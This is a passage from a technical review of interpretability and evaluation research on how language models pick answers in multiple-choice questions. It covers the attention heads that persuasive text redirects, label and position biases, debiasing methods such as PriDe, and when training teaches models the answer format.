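Information about which option is correct may still be present at the same point in the model. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on the inputs to the decision heads' keys in persuaded runs. On new questions, the probes distinguished tokens of the correct option from tokens of the promoted one with 81% to 90% accuracy. But a probe could succeed just by detecting which option the appeal supports.

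### How persuasive text redirects the heads

The appeal has to change the option tokens before a decision head reads them. To find where this happens, Sun and colleagues made versions of the appeals that don't name the promoted answer. In a question about explorers, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", and the options stayed the same. They kept the versions that no longer misled the model, then copied attention outputs at the option tokens between the original and edited prompts.

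The largest effects came from a few middle layers, generally several layers before the decision heads. Copying from these layers changed both the option-routing feature and the answer. The responsible heads attend from the options back to the appeal, especially to names. From the text of the promoted option, these heads directed 39.7% of their attention to the appeal. Pieces of names received 28.6% of that attention, although they made up only 5.5% of the appeal's tokens.

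Two further tests connect these earlier heads to the decision heads. In the first, the researchers changed the earlier layers but held the decision heads' attention at its old values, and much of the effect on the answer disappeared. In the second, they transferred only the decision heads' changed attention to a fresh run, which reproduced much of the effect. The full sequence is therefore as follows:

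1. Earlier heads carry information from the appeal to the option it promotes.
2. The option-routing feature rises on that option relative to the correct one.
3. The decision heads attend to the promoted option instead of the correct one.
4. They copy its identity to the final position, and the model gives its letter.

This route works only if the appeal comes before the options. Option tokens can't draw on later text, so an appeal after them would have to work another way, perhaps by changing the query.

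The route doesn't require matching names, although names help. When the researchers replaced names in the appeals with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the share of appeals that produced a wrong answer fell from 47% to 34% in Llama and from 54% to 27% in Qwen. Among the appeals that still worked, the same decision heads had the largest effects.

The heads also respond to good reasons for changing an answer. Sun and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which a short context leaves a question unanswerable and a longer version settles it. They copied single heads' outputs from the longer version into the shorter one. Copying Llama's decision head alone changed the answer from "cannot be determined" to the supported option in 44.6% of cases, and copying Gemma's did so in 47.4%. For Qwen's two heads, copied individually, the figures were only 6.0% and 1.4%.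 Each moved the scores toward the supported option, but usually not enough to overcome the model's preference for "cannot be determined". The decision heads therefore seem to be part of how these models normally choose an option, and persuasion works through them.

A small trained correction to the decision heads' keys raised Llama's accuracy under persuasion from 54% to 75%, and the model kept 95% of its answers on clean prompts. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy to 22%. Training the same kind of correction on randomly chosen heads in the same layer had almost no effect.

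### Heads that read labels and heads that read options

An appendix by Sun and colleagues compares the decision heads with the correct letter heads in Chinchilla. Both kinds of head attend from the final position to a part of the chosen option, and a tetrahedron describes both, so they are easy to confuse. The main differences are these:

| | Correct letter heads | Decision heads |
|---|---|---|
| Where they attend | The chosen option's label | Mainly the line break after the chosen option |
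| What directs them there | A query that specifies one of the four labels | A signal on the option that marks it for selection |
| What they copy | The letter | A code for which of the four options it is |
| What forms the tetrahedron | Queries and keys | The copied codes |

A correct letter head receives the choice in its query and finds the matching label. A decision head's query is nearly the same in every prompt, and the information that identifies the answer is at the options' positions. Sun and colleagues consider Chinchilla's content gatherers the heads most similar to decision heads, since they also attend to the end of the right option and bring information to the final position.

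The two studies could describe consecutive stages of one process. A decision head or content gatherer would select copper and copy a code for it, and a correct letter head would use the code to find B. No one has traced both stages in the same model. In Llama, the second and third largest gains in the persuasion experiment came from heads in the last two of its 32 layers. These heads might turn the choice into a letter, or they might only strengthen a letter that the decision head had already supplied. Sun and colleagues didn't investigate what these late heads do.

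Lieberum and colleagues considered a shorter route, in which the model moves label information onto the option texts and later reads the letter from there. They ruled it out for Chinchilla because nearly all the heads that write directly to the output attend to labels. That is a fair conclusion about Chinchilla's last step, but it is little evidence of what the content gatherers pick up from the option texts. The decision heads show that other models do read an identity code there.

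### Whether the identity code is a position or a letter

The option tokens already carry the four-way code before a decision head reads them. Along the directions the head can copy, these tokens form four clusters, one for each option. In Llama, the head copies the code almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the code it reads and the code it writes for the same option.

This is consistent with the label-shuffling probes of Wong and colleagues, which could decode the winning option's letter only near the answer. Each option can have its own identity code before the model chooses one, but the winning option's letter can appear at the final position only after the model has made a choice.

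The two accounts differ on what the code represents. If it represents the letter, a decision head selects an option and retrieves its label in one step, as direct scoring predicts. If it represents a position, such as "second", a later component still has to find the label in that position, as in the assembly account. The experiments of Sun and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because their labels always run from A to D in order.

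Evidence from other models is mixed on whether the decision head copies the answer's letter or its place. Patching experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest that the ends of option lines hold the letter, while *MIB* found the answer's place at the last token of the prompt, in middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B. The decision head in the closely related Llama 3 8B is also in a middle layer, layer 17, so it is a plausible source of that place information. The end of an option's line could easily hold both letter and place, and the decision head might copy either or a mixture.

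Shuffled labels would help here too. In the version of the metal question where copper is second but labeled C, one could check whether its code falls in the corner usually occupied by the second option or the third. One could then copy the head's output into a prompt with the usual labels. An answer of B would mean that the head had supplied the option's position, and an answer of C would mean that it had supplied the letter.

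Tulchinskii and colleagues score options using middle-layer heads that they call select-and-copy heads. Like decision heads, these usually give their best scores at the line break after each option, although in some models the label token also works. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that the heads work whatever symbols serve as labels. This is evidence about how the heads select an option, but it doesn't show what they copy, since a head could select copper without using the label and still copy the letter. Their main test with reordered options doesn't show what the heads copy either, because they moved the texts and left the labels in their usual order.

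The decision heads don't seem to select an option by its distance from the end of the prompt. When Sun and colleagues removed the model's position adjustment from these heads' attention, the top option stayed the same in 94% to 100% of prompts. A vector can still encode an option's place in the list, such as "second", without this adjustment, so the result doesn't rule out that the heads use that information.

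### The same kind of head on ordinary text

These simple codes may appear only because the researchers looked at prompts with four lettered options. When Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the queries, keys and outputs of Haiku's answer-selecting head on ordinary text, they found one continuous cloud and no separate clusters.

Luger and colleagues suspect that a full description of this head would need many dimensions. The single routing direction and the tetrahedron of Sun and colleagues would then describe a small part of what such a head can do. This would also explain why models have heads so useful for multiple-choice questions, even though such questions make up a tiny part of ordinary text. Training could produce a general head for retrieving relevant content, with lettered lists as one of its many uses.

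## How later layers produce the letter, and when models learn to do it

Once attention heads have brought the choice to the final position, the model still has to give one letter a higher probability than every other token. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced this step layer by layer in three open models, and tested saved versions of one model to find out when it learned the task.

### Finding models that answer consistently

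Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to know how models succeed at multiple choice, so they first looked for models whose success doesn't depend on one particular format. They tested ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used questions from the colour-copying task, 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, and began each prompt with three solved examples.

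Questions in every task, including the colour task, had the same 12 versions, which put the right option in each of four positions under each of three sets of labels. For each set of labels, the researchers averaged a model's accuracy over the four positions. The model's score was the lowest of these three averages, so a model with 90%, 85% and 40% would score 40%. They kept the best model from each family: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

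The experiments on the internals of these models use only questions that the model answers correctly, so they show more about how a model produces the right letter than about how it produces a wrong one.

### From the choice to the letter in Olmo 7B Instruct

Olmo 7B Instruct has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran it on two versions of a question, with the right option in a different place in each. They then copied the whole vector at the final position from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

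On the colour task, the model kept its original answer when the copied vector came from before layer 24 and switched to the other prompt's letter when it came from layer 24 or later. Earlier vectors probably fail because layer 24 still runs on the receiving prompt, where its heads can read the original options and restore the original choice. Later layers don't undo a change made at layer 24 or after, so most of the information about the choice reaches the final position at layer 24.

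Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 had small effects. Layer 24's effect came from attention, and Wiegreffe and colleagues traced it to a single head by patching heads individually on part of HellaSwag. This head resembles the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in OLMo 2 7B and three other models, but Wiegreffe and colleagues identified it by its effect on the answer, not by where it attends. It could be selecting an option itself or passing on a selection that the model made earlier.

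The logit lens detects the answer slightly later than patching does. The largest increases in the chosen label's logit and probability come from layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model takes a couple of layers to convert the information from layer 24 into higher scores for a letter.

Attention and MLPs contribute differently to this conversion. Here is a simplified example with invented logits, in which B is the right answer:

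| | B | A, C and D | Best other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After MLPs add 7 to every label | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| After attention adds 4 to B | 14 | 10 | 8 |

The MLPs make the model answer with a label, and attention determines which one. In Olmo, the MLPs raise all four labels about equally, especially in layer 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 produces the gap between the chosen label and the others. Attention has about half as many parameters per layer as the MLP (67 million compared with 135 million), but only attention can read the labels from earlier in the prompt. Chinchilla seems to work a little differently, since most of its important MLPs favour one or two particular letters.

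In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads have a noticeable direct effect on any label. The heads that raise the labels are mostly the same ones that separate them, and some of these heads work only for particular letters. The last layer raises the logits of all tokens by the same amount, which doesn't change their probabilities.

The solved examples in the prompt mainly affect how strongly the model prefers a label to other tokens. With examples, Olmo's last few layers raised the chosen label's share of the total probability to nearly all of it. Without them, accuracy was similar, but layer 28 temporarily lowered the labels' scores and the chosen label ended up with a much smaller share, a difference that letter scoring does not show.

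Llama and Qwen showed similar patterns, though in different layers. Within each model, the important layers were mostly the same for all three datasets, even though the model was much more accurate on some than on others. This suggests a model uses the same process to produce a label whether the question is easy or hard. Qwen favoured A at layer 20, perhaps because A is common in ordinary text, but from layer 22 onwards it treated the four letters much alike.

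### When the labels are unusual

Wiegreffe and colleagues report that when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen initially gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. The models then switched abruptly to the actual labels, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. The same happened with the labels O, E, B and P. The paper does not describe this for Llama.

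Patching gave matching results. When the researchers copied vectors into Olmo from prompts with unusual letters, the new label clearly scored highest only from layer 29 onwards, five layers later than when they had moved the option texts. They suggest this late processing could explain why some models struggle with unfamiliar formats, since few layers remain to strengthen the right label after the switch.

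The model may put early probability on A to D because these are the usual answer letters, in which case the probability of all four should rise together. Or it may have selected the second option and started to convert "second" into B, its usual label, before retrieving the actual label, Z. If so, B should be the most probable of the four whenever Z is the correct answer. This shortcut would work in almost every multiple-choice test and fail only when the labels are unusual or out of order.

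Shuffling the ordinary labels would test for this shortcut. If the second option is correct but labelled C, a model that uses the shortcut should favour B in the middle layers and switch to C later.

The results with the labels 1 to 4 differed in that Olmo gave almost no probability to the letters A to D at any layer, probably because numbered lists are common. But layer 29 was again decisive when the researchers patched between lettered and numbered prompts, so the late step can't just be correcting wrongly expected letters.

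### What layers 24 and 29 may encode

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest, only in a footnote and as one possible explanation, that layer 24 encodes the correct option's position and layer 29 encodes its label. Their patching results support this explanation more strongly than the footnote implies.

The answer changed at layer 24 when the option texts had moved, so the vector there must contain a position or a letter, not just the text of the right option. If it already contained the letter, the answer should also have changed at layer 24 when only the labels differed. That change came mainly at layer 29, so position is the best explanation.

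This is evidence for the assembly account, and it agrees with the position pointer that *MIB* found in other models. But every test of the labels alone used numbers or unusual letters, so Olmo might retrieve a label late in those cases but copy the letter together with the choice in an ordinary prompt. Repeating the *MIB* swap at layer 24 of Olmo would test more directly whether the vector there contains a position.

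These experiments are also limited to the final position. Wong and colleagues point out that such experiments may miss a choice that the model made earlier. In Olmo, the choice reaches the final position at layer 24, but the model may have made it before then.

### When the skill appears during training

The Allen Institute publishes versions of its Olmo models from many points in training, so researchers can test when an ability appears. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the colour task to successive versions of the Olmo 7B base model. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, about 12% to 15% of the way through a run of roughly 652,000 steps. The model still did poorly on harder datasets at that point, so it had learned to connect an answer with its label well before it could answer most of their questions.

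At 100,000 steps, the right label already ranked first among the four, which is all that letter scoring requires, but its lead was small. The lead grew large enough for the right label to take most of the probability only after much more training. An evaluator who lets the model write its own reply might therefore detect the skill later in training than one who compares only the four labels.

Even in the fully trained base model, the gaps between the labels' scores remained small on harder questions. On the datasets where the model was less accurate, the right labels' scores varied more and rose less in the last layers, including on questions it answered correctly. A model can thus have fully learned the format and still prefer the right letter only slightly, presumably because it is less sure of the answer.

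A sibling model, OLMo-7B-0424, went through a similar transition on MMLU. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, tracked the model during training with both letter scoring and text scoring. Letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while text scores were already above chance. Letter scores then rose and overtook text scores, which levelled off. Text scoring therefore detected knowledge that the model couldn't yet express as a letter, but it was less informative than letter scoring once the model had learned the format.

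Gu and colleagues found the same pattern across 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the eight weakest models were near chance with letter scoring but above chance with text scoring. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by text.

Newer training runs have the same early phase. *IronLLM* (2026) compares two models trained from scratch, scoring each by answer text and by answer letter on MMLU and two Chinese benchmarks. The text scores rose smoothly and clearly separated the two runs. The letter scores fluctuated around 25% and repeatedly crossed, so the developers relied on text scoring early in training.

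### Model size and the amount of training

Early results suggested that only large models could learn the format. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU with five solved examples in each prompt:

| Model | Scored by label | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did better than chance only when the researchers scored the option texts. Even then it got 32%, which doesn't indicate much knowledge, so these scores alone are modest evidence of a problem with labels. Lieberum and colleagues found stronger evidence with a simpler test that requires no factual knowledge. They asked for the option that contained a given random token, and again only the 70B model did better than chance.

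They thought the skill probably appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for neural networks. Results from later models support this explanation. On the colour task in *MIB*, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B both had perfect scores, and Llama-3.1 8B scored 92%. The Qwen model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the Chinchilla model that failed the random-token test. The two tests aren't identical, but both mainly require a model to find a word and give its label.

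Long training can also give a small model the skill. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 11 trillion tokens. They found that it scored above chance on MMLU when answering by letter after the second stage of training, which ran from 6 to 8 trillion tokens. They concluded that long training can give small models abilities that people usually associate with larger ones.

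The amount of training may not be the only cause, because the developers also changed the data at 6 trillion tokens, doubling the share of code to 20% and adding mathematical web pages. They later found that letter scores improved slightly with a larger share of DCLM, a web dataset they chose partly for its question-and-answer text, which suggests that the kind of text matters too.

The SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million parameters never learned the format. Both scored 25% on MMLU with five examples, compared with 50% for the 1.7B model, according to *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026). They clearly knew some elementary science, since they scored 64% and 70% on ARC-Easy, where the evaluation compares option texts. It is hard to say whether size or training held them back on MMLU, because they had read only 2 and 4 trillion tokens, respectively.

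### Training on multiple-choice questions

Developers can also teach the format directly. The Gamayun Team (2025), in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, compared the letter scores of small models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests:

| Model | Training tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 23.0% | 39.8% |
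| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 31.2% | 45.6% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 50.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 60.0% | 59.7% |

Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so a gain of 14 or more points is unlikely to come mainly from new knowledge. Gemma and Llama had probably learned many of the answers before tuning but couldn't reliably produce the letter. The Gamayun Team argues that models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens have already learned the format and have little to gain.

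Olmo 2 1B doesn't fit this explanation, since it gained nothing from instruction tuning after only 4 trillion tokens. This is probably because its developers had already included Flan, a large collection of instructions and answers, in the last part of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the next generation of models, describes the use of the same Flan data.

The Gamayun Team's own model was trained on only 2.6 trillion tokens, so the team created about 380,000 multiple-choice questions for instruction tuning. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote them from documents already in the training data, so the questions taught the format without adding new facts. The team varied the labels between letters and numbers, capitals and lower case, and different punctuation. Some answers were just the label, and others also included the option text. This variety should make a model less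 likely to rely on one fixed set of labels, although the team didn't test that separately.

These questions were probably not the main cause of the model's improvement, since most of the gain came before the model saw them. Its letter score rose from 29.0% to 43.9% after the team added general instruction data to pretraining. Instruction tuning, which included the specially written questions along with much other data, raised it only to 46.4%.

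Olmo 3 also learned from multiple-choice questions late in pretraining. Its developers used GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and comments from academic parts of Reddit as questions in seven formats. These made up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that stage. In a small trial, a mixture that was half such questions raised MMLU scores by 3 points compared with web pages alone. The trial doesn't show how much of this gain came from practice with the format and how much from facts in the questions. Running the colour task before and after training on the questions would help to separate the two.

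The Olmo 3 developers kept data of this kind out of the main part of pretraining because it has an outsized effect on evaluation results. That effect can also distort comparisons between models if only some of them were trained on the format.

### Training a model to bind labels

A model that has learned to answer with letters may still not bind each letter reliably to its option. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on multiple-choice questions and then moved all the right answers in the test to one label. The 7B model's accuracy on MMLU was 54.6% with the usual order, 65.7% with every right answer at A and 45.6% with every right answer at B.

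They measured this bias as the average change in accuracy over all the labels:

$$\mu_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\text{Acc}_i - \text{Acc}_0|,$$

where $K$ is the number of options, $\text{Acc}_0$ is the normal accuracy and $\text{Acc}_i$ is the accuracy with all the right answers at label $i$. For the 7B model, it was 7.7 points.

The researchers first trained the models to write the option text after the letter, so that "B" became "B: copper". The bias fell to 4.7 points in the 7B model but rose from 3.8 to 5.6 in the 13B model. The mixed result may be because training averages the error over all the tokens in the answer, so a single letter has little effect on the average when the option text is long. Giving the letter more weight reduced the bias to about 3 points in both models.

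Their final method also used wrong answers. It paired the text of a wrong option with a randomly chosen label and penalised the model for giving that answer too high a probability. If $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the wrong answer and $\lambda$ is a chosen limit, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \bar\ell - \log\lambda).$$

An answer whose average is already below the limit receives no penalty. With this method, the bias fell to 2.7 points in the 7B model and 3.0 in the 13B model, and accuracy improved.

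Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement to better symbol binding, but they train against two kinds of wrong answer. In the metal question, "B: glass" pairs glass with the wrong label, so training against it should improve binding. "A: glass" has the right label for glass but is still the wrong answer, so training against it should improve the model's choice of answer.

Consistency across option orders also improved only slightly. On the measure Robinson and colleagues introduced, it rose from 78.9% to 80.8% for the 7B model and from 80.5% to 81.0% for the 13B model. Yet the 7B model's bias fell by about two thirds, so better binding probably explains only part of that drop.

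*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a newer method that fine-tunes a model without an answer key. The training directly reduces a measure of how much the model's answers depend on the order of the options, which can make the model more consistent without teaching it which options are right.

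## Preferences for letters and positions, and answers without the question

A model can produce a letter without properly judging the options. It may favour a certain label or place in the list, or ignore the question and pick an option from clues in the option texts. The reply looks the same as any other answer, so researchers have to change the prompt to find out what happened.

### Telling a label preference from a position preference

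Selection bias is a preference for certain labels or positions regardless of the options' content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured it in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. In one test, they sampled 1,000 MMLU questions, with the right answers spread evenly across the labels. Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C 32.3% of the time. Llama 30B's accuracy on the full MMLU benchmark was 53.1%, but it rose to 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D.

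In these prompts A always comes first, so Llama might prefer the letter A or the first place in the list. Zheng and colleagues used two changes to tell these apart:

1. They shuffled the labels, so that each letter could appear at any place in the list. A model that only prefers the first place would then choose all four letters about equally often, so any remaining lean is a preference for a label.
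2. They removed the labels and had the model answer with an option's text. There is then no letter to prefer, so any remaining lean is a preference for a position.

To measure the lean, they calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is at A, B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU:

| Prompt | Standard deviation, in points | Accuracy |
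|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Labels shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| Labels removed | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling left almost all of the lean in place, while removing the labels got rid of most of it. The lean also shrank without labels in most of the other models, though not always by as much, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that a preference for labels is the main cause. But a model that answers with text no longer has to match that text to a letter, so some of the improvement could come from skipping that step.

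Position preferences varied between models. Without labels, Llama 13B had little lean left, but Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a lot. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the labels slightly increased the lean on MMLU, which suggests that their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled out. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, a 2024 study of models used to judge between two answers, found that position mattered more than the label for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to choose the later answer, while the label mattered more for GPT-4o.

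It is unclear where these preferences come from. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data, which counts against the obvious guess that some letters are more often correct in the training data. A model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects, but they can reverse from one set of questions to another, at least after fine-tuning. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to answer with labels, it leaned towards B on MMLU and away from B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

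### Estimating and removing a label prior

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It treats the probability of a label as the product of two factors:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(k) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(k)\; P_{\text{text}}(o_k).$$

Here $k$ is a label and $o_k$ is the option text next to it. The first factor is the model's prior for the label, and the second is its preference for the text. The sign $\propto$ means the products still have to be scaled to sum to 1.

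Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's preferences in the metal question are 45% for copper, 30% for glass, 15% for rubber and 10% for cotton. Its prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other labels. In the usual order, A gets 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 and B gets 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, so the model answers A, which is glass. An evaluator sees only the scaled products, but can recover the prior by moving the texts round the list:

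| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | glass, 46.2% | copper, 34.6% | rubber, 11.5% | cotton, 7.7% |
| Moved by one | cotton, 18.2% | glass, 27.3% | copper, 40.9% | rubber, 13.6% |
| Moved by two | rubber, 26.1% | cotton, 8.7% | glass, 26.1% | copper, 39.1% |
| Moved by three | copper, 62.1% | rubber, 10.3% | cotton, 6.9% | glass, 20.7% |

Each label is paired with each text exactly once, so if we multiply the four probabilities in a column, the preferences for the texts contribute the same factor to every column, and only the prior makes the columns differ. The fourth root of the product is 0.341 for A and 0.171 for each of the others. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the prior we started with.

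Dividing the first row by this prior gives 1.15 for glass, 1.73 for copper, 0.58 for rubber and 0.38 for cotton. After scaling, copper has 45% and glass 30%, so the corrected answer is B.

In practice, PriDe runs all the rotations on only a small share of the questions, such as 5%. It averages the priors from these questions and uses the average to correct a single run on each of the others. The method doesn't require an answer key.

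The formula assumes that the preference for a text doesn't depend on its position. This can only be approximately true, because an option's tokens can draw on the options before it but not on those after it. The prior also combines the preferences for letters and positions, because B is always the label in second place. PriDe can therefore correct for both but can't separate them.

### What the correction gained

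Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe reduced selection bias and usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and the new answer was usually among the model's original top two. A prior from one subject area also worked in others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested PriDe on 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On questions with at least three options, accuracy changed by an average of 16.7 percentage points when all the right answers were moved from a model's worst label to its best. PriDe reduced this change to 9.6 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.5 points.

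PriDe did much less to stop answers from changing when the options moved. The answers to 3.5% of questions stopped depending on the order, but the answers to another 2.7% started to. If the formula held exactly and every question had the same prior, dividing by that prior would make all the answers independent of the order. The prior is therefore a good guide to which letters a model falls back on when its answer is unstable, but it doesn't fully explain the instability.

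A model's answers can be unstable because it finds two options almost equally good. Ok and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, "heat" still had 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability. A moderate preference for A decided this question only because the model was unsure of the answer.

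The more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the fewer of its answers changed when the options were reordered. The rank correlation across models and benchmarks was −0.95. Within a benchmark, the answers that changed were mostly on questions where the model gave its top two letters similar probabilities.

### The source of GPT-2's preference for A

PriDe's prior adds a fixed amount to each label's logit. A model with a strong prior for A might therefore contain components that raise A's logit whatever the options are. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for such components in the four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

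On questions from five datasets in which A was never the right answer, GPT-2 Large still answered A 97.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, and GPT-2 Small did so 32.1% to 63.0% of the time. The preference also appeared when the questions consisted of random characters or words, so it doesn't depend on sensible content.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$m = \sum_n c_n v_n.$$

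The value vectors $v_n$ are part of the model's weights, so only the coefficients $c_n$ change from prompt to prompt. Li and Gao applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the final position and then to the individual value vectors.

Most of the preference came from one to three MLPs late in each model, and within these from a few value vectors. In GPT-2 Large, a vector in layer 34 of 36 favoured A over the correct letter on every dataset. The tokens it raised most were "A" and words or fragments that begin with A. In GPT-2 Medium, the main vector raised "a", "an" and "another". This suggests that some of the preference is for the English word "a", which looks like a label.

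A few attention heads also contributed. In GPT-2 Small, two heads attended more from the final position to the label A than to the correct label. The last one or two MLPs in each model favoured the correct letter, but not strongly enough to offset the effect of the earlier layers.

Li and Gao then edited the value vectors. With $W_U[k]$ as the direction that raises the logit of letter $k$, the edit was

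$$v_{\text{new}} = v - W_U[\text{A}] + 8\,W_U[\text{correct letter}].$$

Accuracy rose to 100% or close to it in many cases, and GPT-2 Small reached 100% on ARC-Challenge. A model this small is very unlikely to reach that score unaided. As written, the formula adds the correct letter's direction for each question, so the edit itself supplies the answer. The result shows that these vectors can strongly affect the output, but not how well GPT-2 would do without its preference for A. Subtracting the direction for A without adding another would be a fairer test.

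The same problem affects their edit to the attention heads, which swaps the attention on A with the attention on the correct label. This edit worked well mainly for one head in GPT-2 Medium on a two-option dataset, where it brought accuracy to about 92%.

Li and Gao also tested whether editing the value vectors harmed other abilities, and they report some harm but no serious damage on both tasks they tried. The edited models scored 79% to 91% on completing a sentence with the right name, and 96% to 99% on completing a date with a later year. Both tasks are narrow, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary writing, where a vector that promotes "a" and "an" is presumably useful.

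### Heads that respond to the set of labels

A model may also do better with one set of labels than another. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, kept the options in the same order and replaced A to D with i to iv, 1 to 4 or x1 to x4. The accuracy gap between the best and worst set averaged about 10 percentage points. The largest gap was for Mistral 7B on RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions from school English exams, where it scored 80.4% with letters and 54.5% with Roman numerals. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on MMLU varied much less, from 61.4% to 63.8%.

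To find the heads behind this effect in Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues patched one head at a time between prompts that differed only in their labels. A few heads mattered, nearly all of them between layers 15 and 25 of 32. The two strongest attended from the final position mainly to the four labels. One of them, in layer 18, attended most to the label the model then gave.

Yang and colleagues conclude that these heads focus too much on the labels and too little on the options. A more ordinary explanation is that they attend to labels because they fetch the letter of an option that earlier heads have selected, as Chinchilla's correct letter heads do. Patching between prompts that differ only in their labels will find such heads whether or not they cause any bias.

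Switching the heads off gives some evidence that they do cause harm. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU:

| | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.5% | 25.5% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Top 32 heads set to zero | 34.5% | 32.5% | 38.8% | 36.0% |
| Top 32 heads adjusted | 38.1% | 35.9% | 38.1% | 39.5% |

When the researchers switched off the 32 heads with the strongest effects, the model's accuracy rose 7 points from chance with Roman numerals as labels and fell 2 points with the usual letters. So the heads seem to lower accuracy when the labels are unfamiliar, and other parts of the model can mostly compensate for their loss. However, the unchanged model was not far above chance with any labels, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

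The last row shows a gentler correction. Yang and colleagues averaged each head's output over 1,000 questions with all four sets of labels. This average should contain whatever stays the same across questions, including any bias, while the differences from it carry the answer. They then moved each head's output further from its average, changing heads with larger effects more. The gap between the best and worst labels fell from 13.6 to 3.7 points.

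They tested this correction only on Llama 2 7B and only on multiple-choice questions, so whether it harms other abilities is unknown. Such harm is a real concern because the answer-selecting head that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active mostly on text unrelated to multiple choice.

### Whether the effects have shrunk

In the strongest recent models, the order of the options now has very little effect on the answer. Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects, with a one-letter reply. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also asked every question twice in the same order. The table shows how often two replies chose different options:

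| Model | Same order both times | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order of the options changed. A statistical test detected no preference for any letter in the three models, but the test is conservative and could miss a small one.

In the 2023 figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo's shares for the four letters had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.07 to 0.38 points for the three newer models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different MMLU questions and arranged the options differently, but those differences are too small to explain a more than tenfold drop.

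Open models have improved less. The average swing of 16.7 points between the best and worst label comes from models released mostly in 2024 and 2025. In 2023, the six models that Zheng and colleagues highlight had swings of 7 to 31 points on MMLU. Many of the newer models are small, which keeps the average high.

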